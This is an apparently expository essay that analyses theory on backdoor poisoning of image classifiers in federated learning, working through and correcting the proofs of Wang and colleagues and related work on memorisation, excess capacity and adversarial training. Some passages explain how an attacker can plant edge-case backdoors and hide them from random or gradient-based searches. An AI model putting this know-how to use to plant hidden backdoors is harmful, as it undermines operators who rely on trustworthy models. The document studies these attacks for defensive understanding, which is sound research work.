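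A likely reason is that a model with more parameters has more ways to change its answer on one kind of input while leaving its other answers alone. Training by honest participants is then less likely to correct the error by accident. The trend suggests that larger models would be no safer, but even the widest networks tested were small, so applying it to the models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

Using a small model is also a weak defence. Wang and colleagues found that the models that resisted the backdoor better were less accurate on the main task.

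### Why accurate models have to learn rare examples

A model that refused to learn from a handful of odd examples would be much harder to backdoor this way. It would also be less accurate, according to a theoretical argument by Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He measures how far a training algorithm $A$ memorises the label $y_i$ of an example $x_i$ in a dataset $S$ as

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

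where $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example. The value is high if the model gives the label after seeing the example but would not have worked it out from the rest of the data.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of input, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, which makes the distribution long-tailed. Many kinds will then appear exactly once in a dataset of $n$ examples. Some of these are so rare that they will almost never appear again, and learning their labels brings no benefit. Others make up about $1/n$ of all inputs, and learning the label of the single example is likely to improve accuracy on the whole kind. These two cases can't be distinguished from one example, so an algorithm has to memorise the useless examples to benefit from the useful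 ones.

The cost of not doing so appears in a lower bound on the error:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot (\text{expected number of single examples the model gets wrong})$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind of input that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common classes, a model that did not learn the labels of those examples would have to guess, and would get 90% of them wrong. Its error would be about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

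The argument extends to wrong labels. If the rest of the data don't show what a rare example is, and most labels in the dataset are right, then its own label is still the best guess. The algorithm should memorise that label, even though some such labels will be false. An attacker can exploit this by mislabelling rare inputs. Mislabelling common inputs works less well, because the many correctly labelled examples show that the attacker's labels are wrong.

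Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of each dataset and compared those that had seen a given example with those that had not. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorised examples included outliers and mislabelled images as well as useful rare ones. As more direct evidence, they found 1,462 ImageNet test images on which accuracy depended noticeably on a memorised training image of the same class, and 1,298 of these depended on just one. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples.

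Later work has extended the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a follow-up result that uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion about single examples, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

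Techniques that limit memorisation can lower accuracy. Differential privacy, for example, adds randomness to training so that no single example can affect the model much. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. His theory predicts that accuracy will drop most for rare groups. A federation that suppressed rare examples to keep out backdoors would therefore lose the most accuracy for clients with unusual data.

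The theory fits edge-case backdoors better when the correct label can't be inferred from the rest of the data, such as the right class for a person in Cretan costume. A Southwest plane still looks like a plane, and a model that had never seen one would probably classify it correctly, so the model doesn't need to learn one client's "truck" label to be accurate. Training could in principle ignore labels that contradict a confident prediction, but if the model were confidently wrong about a rare input, this would discard the labels needed to correct it.

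## The argument that backdoor robustness is as hard as adversarial robustness

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect backdoors to be hard to prevent. Their Theorem 1 connects backdoors, which are changes to a model's weights, with adversarial examples, which are changes to its inputs. If small changes to some inputs make a network give the attacker's labels, then a change to the weights of one layer can make the network give those labels on the unaltered inputs. They conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which they described in 2020 as a major open problem.

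### What the theorem states

The theorem applies to fully connected networks in which each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero. Let $W_l$ be the weights of layer $l$, and let $x^{(l)}$ be the list of numbers, called activations, that this layer receives when the network's input is $x$. Let $D$ be the ordinary examples and $D_{\text{edge}}$ the edge-case examples, and let $X$ be the matrix with one row of activations for each example in either set.

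The theorem has three premises:

- For every edge-case input, some change shorter than $\varepsilon$ makes the network give the attacker's label.
- The rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so no row is a combination of the others.
- No layer's weights can lengthen a vector, which is written $\|W_i\| \le 1$.

Under these premises, there are new weights $W_l'$ with which the network gives the attacker's label to every unaltered edge-case input and keeps its old answer on every ordinary one. The size of the change is at most

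$$\|W_l' - W_l\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

where $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of edge-case examples and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of $X$. This value is zero if one row is a combination of the others, and close to zero if one row nearly is. For the 784 training pictures of Southwest planes, the square root is 28, so the bound is 28 times $\varepsilon$ even when $\rho$ is 1.

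Wang and colleagues' definition of a backdoor also requires correct answers on all the ordinary examples. The proof only preserves the original network's answers on these examples, so it assumes that those answers are all correct.

### The proof, step by step

The proof changes the weights of a single layer. On an ordinary input, the new weights should produce the same output as the old ones. On an edge-case input, they should produce the output that the old weights produce on the adversarial version of that input. The later layers stay the same, so they turn this output into the attacker's label, as they do for the adversarial version.

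Let $\Delta = W_l' - W_l$ be the change in the weights, and let $e_i$ be the change in the activations of edge-case input $i$ when the attacker alters it. The two requirements become

$$\Delta\, x_j^{(l)} = 0 \;\text{ for ordinary inputs}, \qquad \Delta\, x_i^{(l)} = W_l\, e_i \;\text{ for edge-case inputs.}$$

Together they form one matrix equation, $\Delta X^\top = W_l E$. The matrix $E$ has the column $e_i$ for each edge-case input and a column of zeros for each ordinary one. Because the rows of $X$ are independent, the equation has a solution whatever stands on the right-hand side. The smallest solution is

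$$\Delta = W_l\, E\, (X X^\top)^{-1} X.$$

The length of $\Delta$ is at most the product of the sizes of three factors. The size of $W_l$ is at most 1 by assumption. The earlier layers can't lengthen the difference between two inputs, so each $e_i$ is shorter than $\varepsilon$, and the size of $E$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}$. The last factor, $(XX^\top)^{-1}X$, has size exactly $1/\rho$. Multiplying the three gives the bound.

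The bound depends on the assumption about layer sizes. If layer $l$ and the two layers before it could each double the length of a vector, the bound would be eight times as large.

### A layer with two inputs

Suppose a layer multiplies each of its two inputs by 0.707, so that its weight vector has length 1, and adds the results. The network outputs "airplane" if the sum is above 0.69 and "truck" otherwise. An ordinary plane has activations (1, 0), and a Southwest plane has (0, 1). Both score 0.707, so the network classifies both correctly.

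An adversarial change of length 0.1 can lower the Southwest plane's score to 0.607, which changes the answer to "truck". The attacker can get the same score on the unaltered photograph by lowering the second weight by 0.1, from 0.707 to 0.607. The ordinary plane's second activation is zero, so its score stays at 0.707.

Suppose the Southwest plane has activations (0.995, 0.1), almost the same as the ordinary plane's. Its score is 0.774, and an adversarial change of length 0.1 lowers it to 0.674, which again means "truck". The attacker still can't change the first weight without changing the ordinary plane's score. The second weight now has only a tenth as much effect on the Southwest plane's score, so it has to fall by 1, from 0.707 to −0.293. This change is ten times larger than before and as long as the original weight vector. The upper bound in the theorem rises from 0.1 to about 1.41.

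The proof also gives a lower bound. Subtracting the requirement for an ordinary input $j$ from the requirement for an edge-case input $i$ gives $\Delta(x_i^{(l)} - x_j^{(l)}) = W_l e_i$, and therefore

$$\|\Delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|W_l\, e_i\|}{\|x_i^{(l)} - x_j^{(l)}\|}.$$

In the example, this bound is 0.07 for the distant Southwest plane and 0.999 for the close one. The numerator in the printed theorem is the layer's whole output on the altered input, instead of the change in that output, $W_l e_i$. This can't be right, because it would give the distant plane a lower bound of 0.607/1.414, or 0.43, which is above the upper bound of 0.1. The printed formula is probably a slip, and the version in the proof is the one to use.

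Even the corrected lower bound applies only to weight changes that copy the adversarial output exactly and leave the ordinary outputs unchanged. An attacker only needs the model to assign the intended labels. In the example with the close plane, a change of about 0.67 is enough if the attacker lets the ordinary plane's score drop to just above 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude in the published paper that the change cannot be small when ordinary and edge-case points are close together. In the preprint, they more carefully described this as a limit on "this construction of backdoors".

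### More examples than units

The rows of $X$ can be linearly independent only if the number of examples is no larger than the layer's input dimension. In the 2020 experiments, the fully connected layers at the end of the CIFAR-10 network each have an input dimension of 512, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The premise therefore fails at those layers for the full training set. The theorem doesn't cover the network's other layers, which are convolutional.

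A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper raised a related objection. Neural network activations are generally highly correlated, so the matrix $X$ tends to have low rank, meaning that many of its rows are combinations of others. In that case $\rho$ is zero and the upper bound is uninformative.

The authors replied with a test on a fully connected network of width 2,000 they had trained on MNIST. For 1,000 randomly chosen images, the raw pixels had rank 574, but the first-layer activations had rank 1,000, so the rows were independent. This shows that the premise can hold, at least for a small sample. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, and at most 2,000 of them could have independent activations in a layer of that width. The reply also doesn't give $\rho$, which could be tiny even when the rank is full.

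A better answer to the reviewer is that the premise is stronger than the proof needs. The ordinary activations can depend on one another, because the weight change has to be zero on all of them. Only the edge-case activations must each have a component outside the span of the ordinary activations and the other edge cases. If the ordinary images fill only 400 of a layer's 512 dimensions, an attacker can use the other 112 without affecting the output on any ordinary image. Correlated activations make the printed bound useless, but they may well make the backdoor easier to plant.

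If the ordinary images spanned all 512 dimensions, the exact construction would fail, because only a change of zero would leave every ordinary output unchanged. The attacker would have to accept small changes to the ordinary outputs and hope that few labels change as a result. The theorem gives no estimate of how many labels would change.

The bound can also be very loose even when the premise holds. If the activations of two ordinary photographs are only 0.01 apart, $\rho$ is at most $0.01/\sqrt{2}$, and the bound is at least 141 times $\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}$. Two nearly identical photographs of a cat would have this effect even if they had no bearing on how the network handles Southwest planes.

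### From rare inputs to distant activations

The theorem does not involve probability. Wang and colleagues still take its lower bound as support for choosing edge cases, because the bound grows when edge-case and ordinary activations are close together. This also assumes that rare inputs have activations far from those of ordinary inputs, which is false for Southwest planes if the network ignores their paint.

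Distance is also not quite the right measure. Suppose two ordinary inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an edge-case input has (5, 5). The edge case is far from both, but its activations are five times the sum of theirs, so any weight change that leaves the two ordinary outputs unchanged also leaves the edge-case output unchanged.

For a single edge-case input, the smallest change that meets the proof's requirements has length

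$$\|\Delta\| = \frac{\|W_l\, e\|}{\text{length of the part of } x^{(l)} \text{ that no combination of ordinary activations can reproduce}}.$$

In the two-input example, that part had length 1 for the distant plane and 0.1 for the close one, which explains the factor of ten. An attacker could in principle look for inputs where this part is long. Some may be rare photographs, but according to the formula an artificial pattern would work just as well if it produced activations that ordinary images never do.

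A stronger reason for an attacker to choose rare inputs is that honest clients seldom correct errors on them. The theorem doesn't cover this effect because it leaves out training.

### What "at least as hard" means

The theorem can be turned around. Suppose someone proves that no change to layer $l$ of length $r$ or less gives the network the backdoor. If the premises about independence and layer sizes hold, the network can't have adversarial examples of size

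$$\varepsilon = \frac{r\rho}{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}$$

on all the edge-case inputs. At least one of those inputs must withstand every change shorter than this. With a single edge-case input, the proof of backdoor robustness would double as a proof of adversarial robustness for that input. In this sense, certifying that a network has no backdoor nearby is at least as hard as certifying that it resists adversarial examples.

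The guarantee is much weaker for input changes than for weight changes. With $r = 1$, $\rho = 0.1$ and 784 Southwest pictures, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0036, so a proof of robustness to fairly large weight changes would establish robustness only to tiny input changes.

A more basic weakness is that the independence premise alone guarantees a backdoor, even in a network that no adversarial example can fool. If the rows are independent, the matrix equation has a solution for any outputs the attacker wants. The new weights could therefore copy the layer's output for a photograph of a real truck instead of its output for an adversarial example. The existence of adversarial examples adds only a guarantee that a small weight change is enough, which matters if the server limits the size of updates.

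Wang and colleagues write that the problem of backdoors in a model cannot be solved until the problem of adversarial examples is. But on their own premise, backdoors would still be possible after that, because some setting of the weights will always make the model output the attacker's labels.

But an operator doesn't need to make such weights impossible. It is enough that federated training does not arrive at them. In the toy example with ten clients, such weights existed, but three honest clients with correctly labelled examples kept the model from reaching them. The theorem doesn't address whether an attacker's updates would get through averaging, or whether anyone would notice the result. (Wang and colleagues have separate results about detection.)

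A client can't compute $\Delta$ this way either, because the formula requires the activations of all the ordinary examples, including those that other clients hold and don't share. A real attacker has to find a backdoor by training on its own data, and the experiments are much better evidence that this can work than the theorem is.

So the "at least as hard" claim applies only to the demanding guarantee that no backdoored weights exist within a given distance of the model. It doesn't show that every defence must first solve adversarial examples.

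### Spare capacity as a condition for backdoors

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, start from the learning problem instead of a trained network and ask when poisoned data can produce a backdoor. In their setting, one learner holds all the data and sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker picks a trigger, puts it on examples of one class, labels them as the other, and adds them to the training set. The learner then chooses the classifier that makes the fewest errors on that set.

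Their central quantity is called memorisation capacity. It is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ to which the learner could attach any labels it liked without losing accuracy on ordinary data. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, there has to be an available classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \;\text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

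where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary data and $h^*$ is the correct classifier. This differs from memorisation in Feldman's sense, which concerns rare examples that belong to the data. Manoj and Blum measure the room that is left over after the learner has fitted the data perfectly.

They prove that the attack can succeed if this capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the available triggers can produce, and that it can't if the capacity is zero. Three of their examples show what the condition involves:

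- A linear classifier receives $d$ numbers, but the data occupy only $s$ dimensions. With triggers that can add any fixed vector to an input, the capacity is at least $d - s$. For the layer with 512 inputs and data in 400 dimensions, that would be 112.
- The data spread over a whole convex region, and the classifier is a flat boundary through the origin. Any two such boundaries that agree on all the data are the same boundary, so the capacity is zero.
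- The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches once along the way. A learner that allows five switches has a capacity of at least two, because each extra pair of switches can reverse the label on a tiny island.

The second example shows that sensitivity to small input changes is not enough to make a backdoor possible, because the learner also needs spare capacity. Inputs near the boundary still change label when moved slightly, so small changes can fool the classifier in Wang and colleagues' sense, but a backdoor of the kind that Manoj and Blum define is impossible. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, because data that fill the whole region can't have the independent rows that the theorem requires.

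This fits the finding that wider networks were easier to backdoor, although Manoj and Blum don't calculate the capacity of such networks. Their condition is also too strict to be conclusive for edge cases, because it requires perfect agreement on ordinary data. The memorised sets must therefore have probability zero, whereas edge-case inputs are supposed to be rare but possible. An attacker can usually tolerate a few errors. Even in the example with zero capacity, tilting the boundary slightly would mislabel a small region next to it and barely affect overall accuracy.

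Manoj and Blum also note that Wang and colleagues' attacker targets only edge cases, while their own attacker may want to use the trigger on any example of a class. Manoj and Blum's setting also has no averaging, and the learner tries to fit every example it has, so the poisoned examples can be a vanishing share of the training set as long as there are enough of them.

### Filtering the data or training through the poison

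Manoj and Blum also study a defence based on adversarial training, which normally means training a model on altered inputs with their correct labels. They assume that the defender knows which triggers are possible and can look for a classifier that matches the label of every training example under every trigger. Poisoned examples make this harder. If a spam email carries a watermark and the label "not spam", it contradicts the other spam emails, which the classifier must still label as spam when they carry the same watermark. After training, either the classifier resists the trigger or it still makes errors that reveal the poisoning. In a small test on MNIST, these errors increased with the share of poisoned examples.

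They then compare two tasks. One is to remove enough poisoned examples for this kind of training to work, and the other is to learn a classifier that resists every possible trigger despite the poison. The tasks are nearly equivalent because a method for either one yields a method for the other. The proof allows up to a third of the examples to be poisoned when going from filtering to learning, and up to a sixth in the other direction. The equivalence concerns how much data the methods need, and it extends to computing time only if the defender can do the robust training efficiently.

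This link between the two kinds of robustness is more practical than Theorem 1, but it doesn't apply to edge-case backdoors. A photograph of a Southwest plane is not an ordinary training image with a known trigger added, so its false label doesn't produce the contradiction the defence relies on. A federated server also has no training examples to filter.

### Does adversarial training protect against backdoors?

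Under Theorem 1, backdoor robustness implies adversarial robustness. The theorem gives no reason to think that a network that resists adversarial examples will also resist backdoors, and there is experimental evidence that it may be more vulnerable to them. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) added a small patch to the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class, and left the labels correct. They trained one network normally and another with adversarial training, and measured how often the patch made each network give the target label to test images from other classes.

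| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | normal | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

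On all three datasets, the backdoor worked better after adversarial training. The table also helps explain why Wang and colleagues could call adversarial examples an open problem that year. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by more than ten points, and the network still misclassified about half of the adversarial examples.

Weng and colleagues also tried a method with mathematical guarantees against small input changes. On MNIST, it raised backdoor success from 36.3% to 92.4%.

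They suggest that an adversarially trained network relies less on faint patterns that people can't see and more on clear, visible features, such as a patch that always appears with one label. The meta-reviewer, whose report NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, accepts this explanation but doubts that "trade-off" is the best name for the finding. The meta-reviewer reads the results as showing that robust models use different features, and so more readily pick up triggers that agree with the label. That reading seems safer because it makes the result depend on the type of trigger and leaves open whether adversarial training would help or hurt against a backdoor on natural images.

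These experiments don't necessarily contradict Manoj and Blum's result that adversarial training exposes a backdoor, because the conditions differ in two ways. Weng and colleagues' poisoned images had correct labels, so they didn't contradict the clean ones. Their adversarial training also covered only slight pixel changes, not the patch, which changed a few pixels a lot. Manoj and Blum's defender instead trains against the attacker's actual set of triggers.

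Adversarial training did help one type of defence, which reconstructs the likely trigger from a finished model and then trains the model to ignore it. With a complex watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, this defence left a backdoor success rate of 39.3% in a normally trained network and 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The first network had been poisoned using false labels and the second using correct ones, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. An edge-case backdoor has no trigger for such a defence to reconstruct.

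## The argument that detecting a backdoor is computationally intractable

Wang and colleagues offer two results as evidence that backdoors are hard to find in a trained model, as well as hard to keep out. Proposition 1 is about the computing time needed to be certain that a network makes no errors, and Proposition 2 is about searches that test one input after another. Both describe a finished network, so they apply to models trained in any way.

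### NP-hardness and 3-SAT

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A problem is NP-hard if a method for solving it that is fast in this sense would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none, but nobody has proved it.

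A standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ choices, but checking any one of them is quick.

One can prove that another problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate every 3-SAT formula quickly into a case of that problem with the same answer. A fast method for that problem would then solve 3-SAT quickly too.

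### From a formula to a network

In Proposition 1, a defender has a network $f$ and the correct labelling function $g$. An input is any list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Here, the network has a backdoor if $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input. According to the proposition, deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard.

In the proof, $g$ is a network that returns zero for every input. Wang and colleagues turn a formula with $m$ clauses into a network $f$ that is non-zero somewhere on the cube exactly when the formula can be satisfied. They use only ReLU units, which compute $\sigma(t) = \max(t, 0)$.

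Each variable becomes one input $x_k$, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first layer computes two numbers from it:

$$\hat x_k = \sigma(2x_k - 1), \qquad \bar x_k = \sigma(1 - 2x_k)$$

The number $\hat x_k$ is 1 if the variable is true, and $\bar x_k$ is 1 if it is false. Halfway between, at 0.5, both are zero. For each clause, the network adds up the three numbers that match its terms, using $\hat x_k$ for a plain variable and $\bar x_k$ for a negated one. It then caps the total $t_i$ at 1:

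$$f_i = \sigma(t_i) - \sigma(t_i - 1) = \min(t_i, 1)$$

The output combines the scores of all the clauses:

$$f = \sigma\big(f_1 + \dots + f_m - (m - 1)\big)$$

It is positive only if the scores add up to more than $m - 1$.

The translation is quick because the network is small. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses needs 200 units in the first layer, 860 in the second and one in the output layer. The network has fewer than 200,000 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 experiments.

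### A formula with two clauses

The formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or not C)" is true unless A, B and C all have the same value. It has two clauses, so the output is $\sigma(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$.

| Inputs for A, B, C | Score of "A or B or C" | Score of "not A or not B or not C" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
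| 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the output is positive, but the inputs 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 are not truth values. The proof therefore rounds every input of 0.5 or more up to 1 and every other input down to 0. Rounding never lowers the output, because raising an input that is already at least 0.5 increases $\hat x_k$ and leaves $\bar x_k$ at zero, while lowering an input below 0.5 increases $\bar x_k$ and leaves $\hat x_k$ at zero. After rounding, every number in the network is whole, so a positive output must be at least 1. This is possible only if every clause scores 1, so the rounded input satisfies the formula. In this example, the rounded input is (1, 0, 1), with A and C true and B false.

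The clauses "A" and "not A", shortened from the usual three literals, form a formula that nothing can satisfy. Their scores, $\hat x$ and $\bar x$, add up to $|2x - 1|$, which is never more than 1, so the network outputs zero on the whole cube. A defender who could quickly distinguish networks built this way from the zero network could therefore solve 3-SAT.

The proof is sound, and it proves slightly more than the proposition states. The output is either zero everywhere or reaches 1 somewhere, so the problem stays hard even if the defender ignores small differences in output. It also stays hard for digital images with 256 levels of brightness, because black and white pixels can encode any formula.

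The same rounding argument shows how rare the differences can be. If only one assignment satisfies a formula with 100 variables, every input with a non-zero output rounds to that assignment. These inputs fill at most $2^{-100}$ of the cube, or less than one part in $10^{30}$. Formulas with many satisfying assignments are easier, because random guessing soon finds one.

### What the proposition asks of the defender

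Proposition 1 assumes that the defender has a reference function, which gives the correct answer for every input. This assumption strengthens the hardness result, because the problem remains hard even for a defender who knows every correct answer. No operator has such a function for photographs, and one who did could use it in place of the trained model. An operator without a reference function first has to decide what would count as an error.

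A more serious difficulty is that Proposition 1 counts any difference from $g$ as a backdoor, including ordinary mistakes. The CIFAR-10 network got more than a fifth of test images wrong before any attack, so a defender with the correct labels would find a difference within a few images. For almost any trained image classifier, the answer to the proposition's question is "yes", whether or not someone tampered with the model. An operator wants to know whether an attacker chose some of the errors, which the proposition doesn't address.

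The defender must also find any difference, even one confined to a tiny region of the input space. Random testing works if missing very rare errors is acceptable. If the model makes a certain kind of error on one in 1,000 of the inputs that people submit, a random sample of about 3,000 correctly labelled inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one such error. For an error on one input in 100,000, the sample must contain about 300,000. Rarer errors therefore take more testing to find, which gives an attacker a reason to prefer edge cases. Even after finding an error, such as a Southwest plane that the model misclassifies, the tester would have to recognise that it was more than an ordinary mistake.

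A specific suspicion is easy to check. An operator who suspects a backdoor involving Southwest planes can download photographs of them and run them through the model. Detecting a backdoor is hard when the operator doesn't know what to look for.

### Worst cases and practical verifiers

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method is fast on every network, but some methods may still be fast on most of the networks that people want to check. For example, 3-SAT is NP-hard, yet modern solvers routinely settle formulas with 100 variables while trying only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{30}$ assignments.

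Wang and colleagues acknowledge that encoding formulas in ReLU networks is not a new idea. They mention that Katz and colleagues used it in 2017 to prove that another problem about ReLU networks is NP-hard. The same paper introduced Reluplex, a practical solver for verifying such networks.

Exact verification is possible because a ReLU unit has only two modes, passing its input on or returning zero. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether that function can break a given rule. The difficulty is the number of combinations of modes. The network for the two-clause formula has 11 units and so at most 2,048 combinations, but most of these are impossible. For example, $\hat x_k$ and $\bar x_k$ are never both positive, which reduces the combinations for the first layer from 64 to 27, or to 8 if no input is exactly 0.5.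 A verifier saves time by ruling out impossible combinations early.

Reluplex shows that an NP-hardness proof alone isn't enough to determine whether checking a particular network is feasible. That doesn't mean anyone could check a network as large as the CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 experiments on all possible images. That network has about 150,000 ReLU units, judging by the sizes of its layers.

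Image classifiers are hard to verify even without limits on computing time, because a verifier needs a mathematical statement of the rule to check, and nobody can write down "every picture of a plane gets the label 'airplane'" in terms of pixels. An operator can state narrower rules, such as that a given photograph must keep its label when its pixels change slightly. But a backdoored model could satisfy that rule on every ordinary photograph and still mislabel Southwest planes.

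Proposition 1 also does not show that an attacker can produce a hard case. The networks in the proof encode logical formulas, whereas an edge-case attacker trains a network on mislabelled photographs, and there is no reason to expect that network to resemble a hard formula. An attacker who wanted a hard case would also need to know which input triggers the error. Later cryptographic results are designed to provide both the hard case and the triggering input.

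### Two networks that agree almost everywhere

Proposition 2 uses a simpler pair of networks, each with a single ReLU unit. Let $a(x)$ be the average of the $n$ numbers in an input, such as the average brightness of an image. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues define

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(a(x) - 1\big), \qquad g(x) = \sigma\big(a(x) - \tfrac12\big)$$

The average can't exceed 1, so $f$ is zero on the whole cube. The other network, $g$, is zero unless the average is above 1/2. On a completely white image, where the average is 1, $g$ returns 0.5.

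Let $B$ be the set of inputs whose average is at least 1/2. Outside $B$, both networks return zero and have a gradient of zero, so no tiny change to the input affects either output. A search that uses only outputs and gradients can't distinguish the two networks until it tries an input in $B$.

The argument therefore depends on $B$ being very small. The proposition assumes that the data are uniform on the cube, so each pixel takes an independent random value between 0 and 1. The preprint claims that $B$ has a probability of at most $e^{-n/2}$.

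### An error in the proof, and a repair

The claim is wrong because the probability of $B$ is 1/2. Replacing every $x_k$ with $1 - x_k$ turns an average above 1/2 into one below it, and the two images are equally likely under a uniform distribution. With two pixels, the cube is a square and $B$ is the half above a diagonal, but the preprint's bound would be about 0.37.

The preprint cites Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent random numbers strays far from its expected value. For this distribution, it gives

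$$P\big(a(x) - \tfrac12 \ge t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

where $t$ is the distance above the expected value of 1/2. Since $B$ begins exactly at 1/2, $t$ is zero and the bound is 1, which is true of any probability. The preprint's figure of $e^{-n/2}$ corresponds to $t = 1/2$, so the proof probably treats the expected brightness as zero.

The construction as printed produces two networks that are easy to tell apart. A random image distinguishes them with probability 1/2, so ten independent random images all fail with probability 1/1,024.

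A small change repairs the proof. If $g$ uses a threshold of 3/4 instead of 1/2, then $t$ is 1/4 and

$$P\big(a(x) \ge \tfrac34\big) \le e^{-n/8}$$

For an image of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, the bound is $e^{-98}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. The average brightness of such an image has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so 3/4 is about 24 standard deviations above the expected value. The networks still differ on the white image, where $g$ now returns 0.25.

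The preprint describes the region as having "exponentially low measure", which the published paper changes to "vanishingly small measure". The new wording does not fix the argument, since a probability of 1/2 is neither. The main text of the published paper contains no proof and refers readers to the appendix. None of the published NeurIPS reviews mentions the error. One reviewer wrote that the proofs are valid, and the meta-review calls the paper technically sound.

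### Searches that fail and a search that works

With the repaired threshold, a computer that had tested a billion random images per second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in $10^{16}$ of finding a difference.

A gradient search that uses only the networks' outputs also fails. It starts with an image, calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the difference between the outputs, and moves in the direction that increases the difference. Almost everywhere on the cube, the difference and its gradient are both zero, so the search has no direction to follow, and small random steps don't help either.

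A defender could still find the backdoor by testing a completely white image, which is an obvious choice. The attacker can avoid this by picking a random pattern of black and white pixels. The network then responds only to images whose average agreement with the pattern is at least 3/4. A pixel's agreement is its brightness if the pattern is white there and one minus its brightness if the pattern is black. Checking this threshold still takes only one ReLU unit. If the pattern is chosen independently of the image the defender tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of at most $e^{-98}$ that the image meets the threshold.

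But a defender who can read the weights finds either version immediately. In the repaired construction, every weight is $1/n$ and the threshold is 3/4, so the unit responds to bright images. In the version with a random pattern, the weights are positive where the pattern is white and negative where it is black, so the defender can read the whole pattern from their signs.

Even a gradient search works if it uses the unit's value before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the repaired network, this value is about −0.25 for a typical random image and rises whenever a pixel becomes brighter, so following its gradient leads straight to the white image.

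Wang and colleagues state the limit more precisely in their abstract, which refers to "first-order oracles". A first-order oracle takes an input and returns the network's output and gradient at that input, without revealing the weights. The repaired proposition holds for a defender with only this access. It does not establish the broader claim that no gradient-based algorithm can find the backdoor, because a federated server holds the global model and can inspect every unit. Reading the weights of a trained network with millions of parameters is much harder than reading those of one unit, but the proposition does not measure how much harder.

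### Does the data have to be uniform?

A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper found the passage on the propositions hard to follow without the appendix and asked how strong the assumption of uniform data is. It is very strong, because an image with independent random pixels looks like static, unlike real images.

Whether the region in the repaired proof is rare also depends on the assumption. Wang and colleagues' preprint gives a mean brightness of about 0.13 for handwritten digits, which are white on black in this collection. Reversing the colours to black on white would raise the mean to about 0.87. A typical digit would then lie well inside the region, which has a probability of at most $e^{-98}$ under the uniform distribution.

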